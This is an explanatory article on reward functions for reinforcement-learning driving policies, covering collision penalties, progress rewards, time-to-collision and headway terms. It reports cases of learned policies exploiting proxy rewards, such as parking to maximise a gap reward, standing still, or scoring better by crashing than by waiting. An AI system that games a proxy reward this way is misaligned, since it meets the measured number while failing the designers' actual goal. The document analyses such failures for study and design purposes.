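# Collision metrics and objective metrics in the reward functions of learned driving policies

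## Policies, rewards and metrics in learned driving

A driving policy is a function that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can write one by hand or fit one to recordings of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the policy by trial and error. The policy drives in a simulator, a reward function gives it a number at each time step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of those numbers. Designers usually build the reward function from quantities a simulator can compute at any moment, such as crashes, distances to other cars and speed. The designers' goals for the driving are harder to compute, and a policy can get a high reward while meeting those goals poorly.

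Suppose a car is learning to follow another along a single-lane road. To discourage crashes, the designer gives it one point per second for every metre of gap between its front bumper and the rear bumper of the car ahead. The car ahead travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the gap starts at 30 metres. If the learning car keeps pace, it receives 30 points per second for the whole drive. If it slows to 20 metres per second, the gap grows by 5 metres every second, and after a minute the car receives 330 points per second. If it never moves, it receives 1,530 points per second by then. Training therefore pushes the policy to hang back and eventually to park. The gap is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the designer's goal of getting people where they are going without hurting anyone.

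Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cruise controller to save fuel in stop-and-go traffic. They noted that a car could score well on fuel use and smooth acceleration by stopping, or by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap to the car ahead. So they penalised gaps outside a permitted range and added a penalty that grows with the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed.

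### Observation, action, reward

Their controller is trained in a simple loop. At each step the policy receives an observation consisting of the car's own speed now and over the last half second, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and delayed information about traffic up to a kilometre ahead. It outputs an action, here an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward, the reward function returns a number, and the loop repeats. Other policies observe camera images or laser scans and also control the steering, but they use the same loop.

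An episode is one drive. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and found that episodes commonly end when the car collides, reaches its destination, strays too far from its path or runs out of time. Some designers also end the episode if the car stands still for too long, often 30 to 60 seconds. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. It varies because traffic differs between drives and most policies choose their actions partly at random during training, so the algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average over many drives.

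Most training also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, describe γ as the trade-off between immediate and future reward. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward one minute away keeps only 0.99^600, or about 0.24 per cent, of its original value. Lichtlé's team used γ = 0.999 with one decision per second and drives of 50 seconds, so a reward at the end kept about 95 per cent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, regard discounting as an aid to learning, not as part of the task, and compare drives by their undiscounted total rewards.

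Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training algorithm. It runs the current policy for a batch of drives, estimates whether each action led to more reward than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO clips its objective so that an update gains nothing by moving an action's probability beyond a set limit, usually 10 or 20 per cent from its old value. This keeps one lucky batch from ruining the policy.

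### The goal, the metric and the reward

The goal of the driving, the metric used to judge a finished policy, and the reward used to train it are different things, though people often confuse them. In the fuel-saving work, the goal was to burn less fuel in traffic. The metric was the average miles per gallon of all the simulated vehicles over complete drives. By that metric, the controllers saved more than 15 per cent on drives with many stop-and-go waves, while controlling only 4 per cent of the cars. The reward was a sum of four penalties at each step: for the fuel use of the car and the 24 cars behind it, for the square of its acceleration, for a gap outside the permitted range, and for time headway. A short time headway was not itself a goal, but without that penalty the policy would find an easy way to increase its reward without driving as intended.

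Miles per gallon also does not measure how many vehicles get through per hour. Lichtlé and colleagues report that this number fell because the controlled cars opened larger gaps, and the drop might well matter to the drivers further back.

A metric that measures a policy's performance well can still make a poor reward, because a learning algorithm may not be able to use it to improve a policy step by step. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) make this distinction explicitly in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*. A designer may then train on a different reward and keep the metric for the final comparison, which is reasonable as long as nobody confuses the two.

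Published work does not always keep rewards and metrics apart. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers whose rewards included reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour thought to help. Only three of the eight reported the return of the finished policies; the others gave different performance measures. If a policy crashes often and its return is not reported, a reader cannot tell whether training failed to maximise the reward or succeeded with a reward that penalises crashes too little. The first problem calls for longer training or a different algorithm, but with the second, a better algorithm may still produce a policy that crashes often.

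The goal is the hardest of the three to define. Knox's team list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car, and note that passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will weigh these differently. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches what these people want. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) still listed the lack of robust ways to evaluate a reward function among the field's problems.

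Two families of proxy recur in this literature. A collision metric is based on crashes or closeness to a crash. An objective metric measures the outcome the driving is meant to achieve; "objective" here means "goal", not "impartial". Average speed fits neither family well, because it measures how fast cars move but not whether they reach their destinations.

| Quantity | Definition | When its value is available |
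|---|---|---|
| Gap (collision metric) | metres from the front bumper to the car ahead | every step |
| Time headway (collision metric) | gap divided by the following car's speed | every step, if the car is moving |
| Time-to-collision (collision metric) | gap divided by closing speed | every step, if the car is closing in |
| Collision count (collision metric) | number of crashes | at the step of the crash |
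| Average speed | mean speed of the vehicles on the road | every step |
| Travel time (objective metric) | seconds from departure to arrival | on arrival |
| Outflow (objective metric) | vehicles leaving a stretch of road per hour | as vehicles leave |

Traffic researchers often write "headway" for the distance in metres, so the unit is worth checking in any paper that rewards it.

Gap size, collision count and arrival are all proxies for the goal of driving, and some are closer to it than others. Gap size is the furthest, because a large gap makes only one kind of crash less likely and is not itself a reason to travel. Collision count is closer because avoiding crashes is part of the goal, but a car that never leaves its parking space has a perfect count. Arrival is closer still, but a car can arrive after frightening its passengers and blocking a junction.

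### What makes a metric convenient

Even if objective metrics lie closer to the goal, designers have a mostly practical reason for not simply rewarding them. A simulator already has to track the position and speed of every vehicle, so gaps, speeds and crashes take little extra computation to obtain. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) introduced traffic-control software in which the reward is defined as a function of metrics that the simulation supplies, such as the average speed of all vehicles and the number of hard-braking events.

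Such quantities also suit the learning algorithm. A gap or a speed has a value at every step, so the policy gets feedback from its first seconds of driving, long before it can complete a route. The designer doesn't need to forecast anything either. Even time-to-collision is just the current gap divided by the current closing speed, on the assumption that neither car changes speed. When the car brakes, the closing speed falls almost at once, so the reward changes within a step or two and credit goes to roughly the right action. The collision count gives less frequent feedback, since it stays at zero for nearly the whole drive, but a crash usually follows soon after the mistake that caused it.

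Arrival and travel time are known only at the end of a drive. In a twenty-minute drive with ten steps per second, the policy takes 12,000 actions before it gets this feedback, and the single number it receives doesn't show which actions helped. Knox and colleagues therefore call driving a task with delayed feedback, and think the delay partly explains the temptation to reward intermediate behaviour.

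Outflow is worse in one respect, because it depends on every vehicle. Cui and colleagues simulated a merge on Interstate 696 in Michigan, where a car drives about 5.1 kilometres after the merge before it leaves the simulated road. At 16.3 metres per second, the average speed of the human-driven traffic in that simulation, this takes a little over five minutes, or about 620 steps of half a second. A considerate move at the merge therefore affects the outflow hundreds of steps later, and its effect is mixed with those of hundreds of other, mostly unrelated vehicles. The problem is worse when each car learns from its own reward because, as Cui and colleagues observe, a car has left the simulation and collects no more reward by the time its behaviour affects the outflow.

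Designers therefore look for substitute rewards that arrive sooner. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that some designs give a reward only at the destination, one adds rewards at 40 and 60 per cent of the way, and many reward the distance covered or the speed at each step. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rewards at each step with one at the end. At every step, its reward adds a term for metres gained along the lane and a term for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and subtracts a term for distance from the centre of the lane. Only the reward at the end of the episode depends on how the drive turned out, with a bonus for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

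Rewards of this kind are still normal in 2026. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes rule-based rewards that combine collisions, time-to-collision, progress and smoothness into a single number, alongside learned reward models for qualities too hard to write down as rules. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) observes that most reward functions add their terms together and so lose any ranking among them. Policies have become much better at driving, and recent ones reach expert-level accuracy in closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the car meets next, according to *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026). If anything, this improvement makes the choice of reward matter more. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

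### Simulators and simulated drivers

Three simulation platforms come up repeatedly in this research. SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually on road networks as large as a city. Flow, developed by Wu and colleagues, connects SUMO to reinforcement learning so that a learned policy can control some of the vehicles. CARLA is an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, with three-dimensional towns, changeable weather and simulated cameras and laser scanners. nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, tests planning software on scenes from recorded city driving.

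The learned policy needs other drivers around it, and in the traffic experiments these are usually copies of the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used this formula for how a driver follows the car ahead to reproduce jams on German motorways. It sets the acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

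Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance covered in the preferred time headway T, and an extra distance when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constants a and b are a maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. With the values that Wu's team give as typical (v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², s₀ = 2 m), a driver travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car at the same speed, accelerates gently at 0.5 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the desired gap increases from 22 m to about 63 m and the driver brakes at about 1.7 m/s².

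Traffic researchers like the model because it reproduces stop-and-go waves. It is also collision-free by design, since the braking term responds to closing speed. A policy trained only among drivers that follow this model therefore gets no practice with a distracted driver behind it, which matters for collision metrics in particular.

Most published reward functions come from research, since companies that develop driverless cars seldom publish theirs. Some of the researchers work in industry (most of the team behind *Reward (Mis)design* were at Bosch, and Cui's team included an engineer from General Motors), but a reward in a research paper may not resemble one in a product. The papers can also omit important details. Of ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, and they had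 to write to the authors for the rest. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists the coefficients of two rewards for policies trained with PPO. The simple one has terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The complex one adds terms for comfort, lane position, speed and several other factors, and raises the collision coefficient from 0.5 to 3.0.

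## Penalties for collisions

How much crash risk a reward function allows depends on how the collision penalty compares with the reward for making progress and with whatever the car receives for staying still. A penalty of 3 points is severe if a whole journey earns 1 point, and trivial if every second of driving earns 50. The collision coefficients of 0.5 and 3.0 in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* therefore mean little on their own.

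### The price of a crash in kilometres

Suppose a car earns 1 point for driving a route of L kilometres, spread evenly over the distance. A parked car earns nothing, and a crash subtracts C points. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 0.5 points, so its return is 0.5 − C.

Suppose a policy completes n routes for every route on which it crashes. Its total reward over those drives is n + 0.5 − C, which equals the parked car's reward of zero when n = C − 0.5. The car has then driven n full routes and half of another, which makes (C − 0.5 + 0.5) × L, or C × L kilometres per crash. A policy that crashes less often than once every C × L kilometres gets more reward by driving, and one that crashes more often gets more by staying parked.

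For a route length of L = 10 km and a crash penalty of C = 10 points, the break-even point is one crash per 100 km. Each kilometre earns 1/L points, so offsetting one crash takes C × L kilometres of driving, wherever on the route the crash happens. If it happens halfway, for example, the policy earns 9.5 points over 9.5 routes, then loses a net 9.5 points on the drive that ends in the crash. If the designer instead awards the whole point on arrival, that drive earns nothing before the penalty, and the break-even distance rises slightly, to 105 km.

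The same trade-off applies to decisions during a drive. With C = 10, completing the last kilometre of the route adds 0.1 points, and a 1 per cent chance of a crash reduces the expected reward by 0.1 points. Training therefore favours finishing the route if the risk on that kilometre is below about 1 per cent, and stopping short if it is higher. On a 1 km route, the same penalty of 10 would allow a crash every 10 km, so a crash penalty can't be interpreted without the route length and the progress reward.

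### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2021, and again in the 2023 journal version of their paper, for reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten closely, but collisions appeared to be impossible in the task for one of them. For each of the other nine, they estimated the return of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and the return of a car that stays parked. They presumed that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive with the crash a higher return.

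In some reward functions, the penalty for a collision is very small compared with the reward for driving. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress. In the reconstruction by Knox and colleagues, it deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage and another 2 for leaving the lane, so wrecking the car was about as bad as losing two metres of progress. Over a 1 km route, the drive with the crash scored 501 and the parked car scored 0. A 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout deducted 10 points for a collision but gave 49 points per second for driving at 5 metres per second, so about a fifth of a second of driving offset a crash.

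These returns are undiscounted estimates, and where a paper did not give a route length, the team usually assumed 1 km. One of the seven failures was a reward for a racing video game, which the team says should not be held to real-world safety standards. Arriving safely scored higher than crashing under all nine reward functions, so ranking a crash above staying put does not mean that training would produce a policy that seeks out crashes. The ranking matters when the policy cannot drive safely, for instance in weather it can't handle, and should stay put.

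A stricter test of the two reward functions that passed measures how much crash risk makes driving no better than not moving. It is based on the idea from utility theory that, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability p of the good outcome at which a gamble between the good and bad outcomes is worth exactly as much as the middling one. Here the good outcome is arriving, the bad one is crashing halfway and the middling one is not moving.

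The reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection gives 1 point for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that the path is 20 metres long and that crossing takes four seconds.

1. Work out the three returns. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1.
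2. Solve −1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) for p. The answer is 0.835.
3. Convert p into crossings per crash. The ratio p/(1 − p) is about 5.1.
4. Convert crossings into distance. Five and a bit crossings of 20 metres, plus the 10 metres driven before the crash, come to about 111 metres.

Under this reward, a policy that crashes every 120 metres scores higher than one that waits. The result depends on both the time limit and the crash penalty. Isele's team allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. With that limit and everything else unchanged, the waiting car scores −3 and the break-even distance drops to about 47 metres.

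The other reward function that passed came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds. Its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, or more than 2,300 points at the system's average speed of about 1.35 m/s. The break-even point is still only 1.02 km per crash, because the route is 40 metres long and a car that stands still for the full two minutes loses 120 points.

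For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted the distance American drivers travel between police-recorded collisions. To estimate the risk for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they multiplied the risk for that age group, which has the most crashes per kilometre, by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, from LeTS-Drive, driving would score higher than not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

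These factors also imply a crash penalty. If 1.02 km is one two-thousandth of the distance a drunk teenager drives between crashes, the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes and a sober one about 75,000 km. On the 10 km route from the earlier example, matching the drunk teenager takes C = 200 and matching the sober one takes C = 7,500. Matching drivers in their fifties, who go furthest between crashes, would take a higher C. These figures are rough, and the human crash rate leaves out unreported bumps. A simulator that counts every touch counts more events, so the matching penalty for each would be smaller.

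### The car that will not move

One objection to C = 7,500 is that no policy would learn to drive with it. At the start of training, a policy may crash every hundred metres or so. On a 10 km route, it would lose 750,000 points in crashes for each point it earned by making progress. It would score higher by not moving, which is the right behaviour for a policy that crashes this often, so training would teach it to stay still before it had learned to steer.

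Knox and colleagues accept that this problem can occur. Their suggested remedies include starting training from a policy that is already fairly good, and starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its real value as the driving improves. They object to keeping the penalty low permanently, because the penalty a policy can learn under depends on its current skill, whereas the risk people are willing to accept does not.

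The C × L rule gives a rough idea of how such a schedule would go. Driving earns more reward than parking only while C × L is smaller than the distance the policy covers between crashes. On the 10 km route, C must be below 0.01 for a policy that crashes every 100 metres, and can rise to just under 10 once the policy covers 100 km between crashes. Knox and colleagues proposed the gradual increase without testing it and left a demonstration to future work.

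*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a more recent and very successful design, kept the penalty small throughout. It trained a policy in CARLA with 100 points for completing a route and a penalty of 1 point for a collision, which also ended the episode. The penalty was low so that the policy would not lose reward for starting to drive early in training. This reward does badly on the crash-versus-parked test. A crash halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, and on the 1 km training routes a policy would have to crash every 10 metres to score as low as a parked car. Yet the trained policy hit other vehicles at about a seventh of the rate of Roach, an earlier planner also trained with PPO. It had 30 times as much training data as Roach, so the reward doesn't explain all of the improvement, but a lenient crash penalty evidently did not prevent a large one.

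In practice, some policies do learn to stand still, and a heavy crash penalty is not the only cause. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a policy with Roach's reward, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading. When they quadrupled the number of samples per update, the policy got stuck standing still on many routes. Standing still already earned the full reward for position and heading.

### A reward with only penalties

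*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, uses a reward with two penalty terms and nothing for progress. Under such a reward, driving is never worthwhile, however far the policy travels between crashes. The collision term is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, so the penalty starts at one metre and reaches 1 point at contact. The off-road penalty starts one metre inside the edge of the road and reaches 2 points one metre beyond it.

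No drive can score above zero under this reward, and a car standing in its lane with nothing near it scores exactly zero. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a policy that never moves would therefore be optimal in reactive traffic, where other drivers brake for obstacles. The trained policy drove anyway, and they give two reasons for this.

Lu and colleagues trained their policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, using an objective that combined the reward with a term that rose when the policy chose the same actions as the recorded driver. They expected imitation to teach ordinary driving and wanted the reward only to indicate what was dangerous.

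The second reason is that standing still often led to a crash in that simulator. The other cars replayed their recorded movements whatever the learned car did, so if it stopped in a busy lane, the recorded car behind would drive into it and the policy would get the collision penalty.

A version trained on the reward alone, with no imitation term, still covered 71 to 78 per cent of the distance that the recorded driver covered, depending on the training data, so imitation cannot explain that progress. Replayed traffic probably explains part of it. The test design may also contribute, because each test was a ten-second piece of a real drive and a moving car covers some ground before it can stop. Jaeger and colleagues describe both effects in nuPlan, where the car starts at the human driver's speed.

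When Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth of their data and tested on ordinary driving, the reward-only policy collided or left the road in 5.6 per cent of the segments, compared with 2.8 per cent for the version that also imitated. It was the worst of the four methods they compared, even though its reward covered only safety. In one example, it slows down in the middle of an intersection and another car hits it from behind.

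Adding a small reward for progress made the car go significantly further with no major loss of safety, while adding a large one made its driving worse. This fits the argument about weighing crashes against progress, since even a small progress reward means that enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a crash, and it rewards the car for moving at all.

### Ending the drive at the crash

Some designers leave out an explicit crash penalty because a crash usually ends the episode. The car then loses the reward it would have earned during the rest of the drive, and this loss acts as a penalty.

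*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) calculates the size of a "hidden collision penalty" for one-tenth-scale cars learning to race on an indoor track. When a car hits the wall, a separate controller backs it out and the learned policy resumes driving. The usual learning algorithm nevertheless treats the collision as the end of the episode and values everything after it at zero. The hidden penalty is the reward this wrongly discards. Measured from the moment of the crash, it equals γ^τ × V, where τ is the number of steps the recovery takes and V is the return the car can expect once it is driving again.

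Under this formula, the hidden penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because a crash with a quick recovery should have reduced the return very little. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the algorithm discards 55 per cent of V if the recovery takes three seconds, and 82 per cent if it takes one. Honda and colleagues changed the calculation so that a crash reduces the return only through an explicit penalty and the time lost in recovery. Their cars learned to drive faster than cars trained the usual way, in simulation and on the real track.

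Ending the episode after a serious crash is realistic for road driving, because a full-size car does not reverse out and carry on. The policy loses its future reward, but discounting can make that loss small. If a car earns r points per step, its discounted future reward is worth at most r/(1 − γ). With the settings Jaeger and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, that is 100 steps of reward, or ten seconds of driving, however long the journey. Without discounting, a crash halfway along the route forfeits 50 points. With discounting, the loss on a 1 km route is about 4.6 points at their policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h, plus the explicit penalty of 1.

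In racing, the loss of future reward can deter crashes without a separate penalty, because a fast car always has plenty of reward just ahead of it. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, argue that explicit crash penalties make a policy overly cautious, so they relied on this loss instead. After more than 15,000 collisions in training, their policy lapped unfamiliar tracks in a scaled-down car 12 per cent faster than a human demonstration.

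In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied the method to avoiding crashes on roads. They trained a policy to overtake 15 simulated race cars. The reward at each step was 5 × T², where T is the throttle between 0 and 1, with a deduction for jerking the steering from one extreme to the other. A crash had no direct penalty, but it could lose the policy up to 500 points of future reward at full throttle and γ = 0.99. They trained a second policy to drive against the flow of the race and dodge oncoming cars.

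The policy trained against oncoming traffic and the ordinary overtaking policy were then tested on one-tenth scale cars at a model intersection, with ten trials for each direction of approach. The first avoided 60 per cent of head-on collisions, compared with 30 per cent for the overtaking policy and 10 per cent for a conventional controller. When the other car came from the side, both learned policies avoided 70 or 80 per cent of collisions, one more in ten trials than the controller. A policy can therefore learn evasive driving without a crash penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether leaving the penalty out helped, because it had no version of the same policy trained with one.

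An advantage of this approach is that the hidden penalty grows automatically as the policy improves. A policy early in training loses little by crashing because it would have earned little future reward, while a skilled policy loses much more. This is close to the schedule that Knox and colleagues suggested, but the penalty stops growing at the value of the future reward, which is unrelated to the risk people would accept.

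Ending the episode after a crash is a weak deterrent when little reward remains. Near the destination, a car that crashes loses only the reward for the last few metres. In nuPlan, the simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a crash after finishing the route would not reduce the route reward. Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small bonus for every moment without a crash so that avoiding crashes would still increase the reward.

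Stopping the rewards after a collision also cannot make a car stay parked in dangerous conditions if every step of driving earns a positive reward. A car that crashes keeps what it has already earned, so it still ends up with more than if it had never set off.

When rewards are negative, ending the episode at a crash can encourage crashes. Isele's intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points at each step. Without its 10-point crash penalty, a car that crashed after one second would score −0.05, while one that waited 20 seconds for a safe opening would score −1. Crossing safely would still score highest, but a policy that could not yet do that would do best by crashing as quickly as possible. A reward that penalizes time therefore also needs an explicit crash penalty.

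### What a collision count leaves out

Even a large penalty has the wrong effect if it is the same for every crash. If scraping a bollard and hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h both lose 10 points, a policy gains nothing by choosing the bollard. It also gains nothing by braking once a crash has become unavoidable, and if the reward increases with speed, braking lowers it.

Some designers scale the penalty to deal with this. Honda and colleagues make it proportional to the car's speed just before impact, so halving the speed halves the penalty. In LeTS-Drive the penalty grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of an impact does, so slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts it from 100,500 points to 25,500. Another of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined takes away 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so denting another car's door is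 penalised as much as killing a pedestrian. A penalty purely proportional to the learned car's own speed is zero if the car is standing still when a lorry runs into it.

Fault is harder to put into a formula. CARLA's scoring counts a collision against the learned car even when another car runs into its back. Jaeger and colleagues found such collisions to be one of their policy's two main failures, in scenes where the other car had run a red light. nuPlan's scoring counts only collisions that are the learned car's fault. A policy trained to avoid every collision is penalized even for crashes it could not have prevented, and may become overcautious. But if only at-fault collisions count, and the rule always assigns fault to the car behind, the policy can brake sharply in traffic without a penalty when another car hits it from behind.

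Lu and colleagues' analysis of 40 failures of their combined policy shows how much can depend on this choice. In 7 of them, the learned car drove into another vehicle and was at fault. In 15, another car hit the learned car after the learned car had departed from the recorded drive. The reward counted these 15 as collisions too. A real driver might have braked in many of them, but the other cars were replayed from recordings and could not react.

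*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the reward terms of GT Sophy, a learned racing driver for the video game. One is a complicated penalty based on an estimate of who caused a collision, and another is a constant penalty for any contact with another car. With both terms, contact is always penalized, even when that estimate is wrong.

A collision count also misses crashes between other vehicles, including those the learned car causes. For example, the learned car may cut into a lane and force the driver behind to brake hard, so that a third car hits that driver's car. None of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues set out in full has a term for a crash between other vehicles. Adding one would not be enough if the simulated drivers follow the collision-free Intelligent Driver Model, because the third car would always stop in time and the new term would never penalize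 the lane change.

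## Gaps and time-to-collision as rewards

A policy penalised only for crashes learns nothing from a near miss, because passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare earns the same reward as leaving two metres. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues criticise crash-only rewards for this and recommend adding a second term that has a value at every step and grows with the risk. Designers usually build this term from the gap, the time headway or the time-to-collision (TTC).

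If s is the gap, v the speed of the following car and v₁ the speed of the car ahead, the time headway is s / v. The TTC is s / (v − v₁) if v is greater than v₁, and infinite otherwise.

A car travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car at 20 m/s, has a time headway of 1.2 seconds and a TTC of 6 seconds. If the car ahead were also travelling at 25 m/s, the headway would still be 1.2 seconds but the TTC would be infinite.

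TTC comes from road-safety research, which needed a substitute for crash data. Crashes at a single junction are so rare that engineers may wait years to find out whether a new layout is dangerous. Researchers can collect enough data sooner by studying traffic conflicts, encounters that could end in a collision, because these are far more common than crashes. *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (2023) traces this approach to Perkins and Harris in 1968 and credits TTC to Hayward in 1972.

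A collision penalty gives little feedback once a policy drives fairly well. If the policy averages 10 m/s, makes ten decisions per second and crashes every 100 km, it gets one crash penalty in 100,000 steps. A time-to-collision (TTC) term gives more feedback, and gives it before the crash. One of the rewards in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* subtracts 1 point for a collision, and 0.2 × (1 − TTC/1.5) at every step with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. At ten steps per second, a car that drives at an obstacle without braking gets 14 of these smaller penalties before it crashes, about 1.4 points in total. Braking reduces these penalties immediately, so training can reinforce braking even on drives that still end in a crash.

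### How well near misses predict crashes

Researchers usually validate a measure like TTC by using regression to check whether places with more conflicts also have more crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) gives two reasons to distrust the result. The ratio of crashes to conflicts is hard to keep stable, so a ratio from one set of roads may not hold on another, and the ratio hardly reflects how a crash physically happens.

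There is also no agreed TTC threshold for danger. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), it is unclear how much collision risk a TTC between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds represents, and many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way from near misses to a crash probability. Researchers record the closest encounters, fit a curve to them and extend it to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. Suppose the smallest TTC in an hour of traffic at some junction is typically m = 3 seconds, with a spread of σ = 0.4 seconds. Under the standard model, the probability of a crash in any given hour is

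1 − exp(−(1 + ξm/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ describes how quickly extreme encounters become rarer. With ξ = 0.1 the model predicts a crash about every 11 days. With ξ = −0.1 it predicts one about every 120 years. Both curves could fit a few weeks of near misses reasonably well, and this is the trouble that *Simulating the Unseen* finds with the method: it depends on assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

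*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues using sensor data from driverless cars. In 2025 they calculated TTC in two dimensions on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and fitted extreme value models to estimate crash risk in real time. In 2026 they extended the method to whole corridors and to near misses with roadside infrastructure. These studies do not use the risk estimates to control a car. The rewards described below do not base their TTC penalties on a crash probability, so their thresholds and weights are mostly chosen by engineering judgement.

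### Two cases that mislead TTC

Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres, both travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is constant, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower takes one second to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 1 metre and the follower is 8 m/s faster, so even if it brakes equally hard, the cars collide about 1.1 seconds after the leader began to brake. The TTC drops below 1.2 seconds 0.44 seconds after the leader begins to brake, which is 0.7 seconds before the crash.

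Time headway is a better measure in this case, where it was 0.17 seconds. If both cars can brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the follower's speed times its reaction time, so the follower needs a headway longer than its reaction time. At 30 m/s with a reaction time of one second, it needs a gap of more than 30 metres.

A collision penalty may not correct tailgating during training. A simulated policy that follows 5 metres behind another car and brakes a tenth of a second after it loses only 3 metres of that gap, so it could tailgate for thousands of drives without a collision. On a real road, slower sensing and slower brakes could use up the remaining 2 metres.

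TTC can also overstate danger. A car that closes at 10 m/s on another 40 metres ahead has a TTC of 4 seconds, which a reward with a 5-second threshold would penalise. If the car ahead holds its speed, the following car can avoid a collision by braking at 10² / (2 × 40) = 1.25 m/s², which is gentler than the comfortable braking rate in the Intelligent Driver Model's typical settings. The braking needed equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so a car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s with the same TTC needs to brake at 3.75 m/s², three times as hard.

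In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues report the argument that TTC is preferable to headway because a small TTC marks situations that demand an immediate response, whereas a small headway may be harmless. This seems right for small values, but the tailgating example shows that a large TTC is no evidence of safety, and a policy trained on TTC will spend nearly all its time at large values.

### Closing in without a penalty

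In *Z-Merge*, Ibork, Won and Das (2026) trained cars to cooperate where a ramp joins a motorway. Their reward subtracts exp(−TTC) if a car's TTC to the one ahead is 1.2 seconds or less. The penalty jumps from 0 to 0.30 at the threshold and approaches 1, the penalty for a collision, as the cars near contact. They cite a 2001 study of the time headways that motorway drivers prefer as the source for the threshold. But a steady headway of 1.2 seconds is normal driving, whereas a car with a TTC of 1.2 seconds is about to crash.

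This penalty starts too late at high closing speeds. Cars in *Z-Merge* can brake at up to 4.5 m/s², so one closing at more than 10.8 m/s when its TTC reaches 1.2 seconds can't brake in time unless the car ahead speeds up. The penalty barely applies at low closing speeds. A car closing at 1 m/s gets none until the gap is 1.2 metres, and if it then matches the leader's speed, it can stay there without penalty. Another term rewards driving close to the speed limit, and no term rewards a longer gap within the lane.

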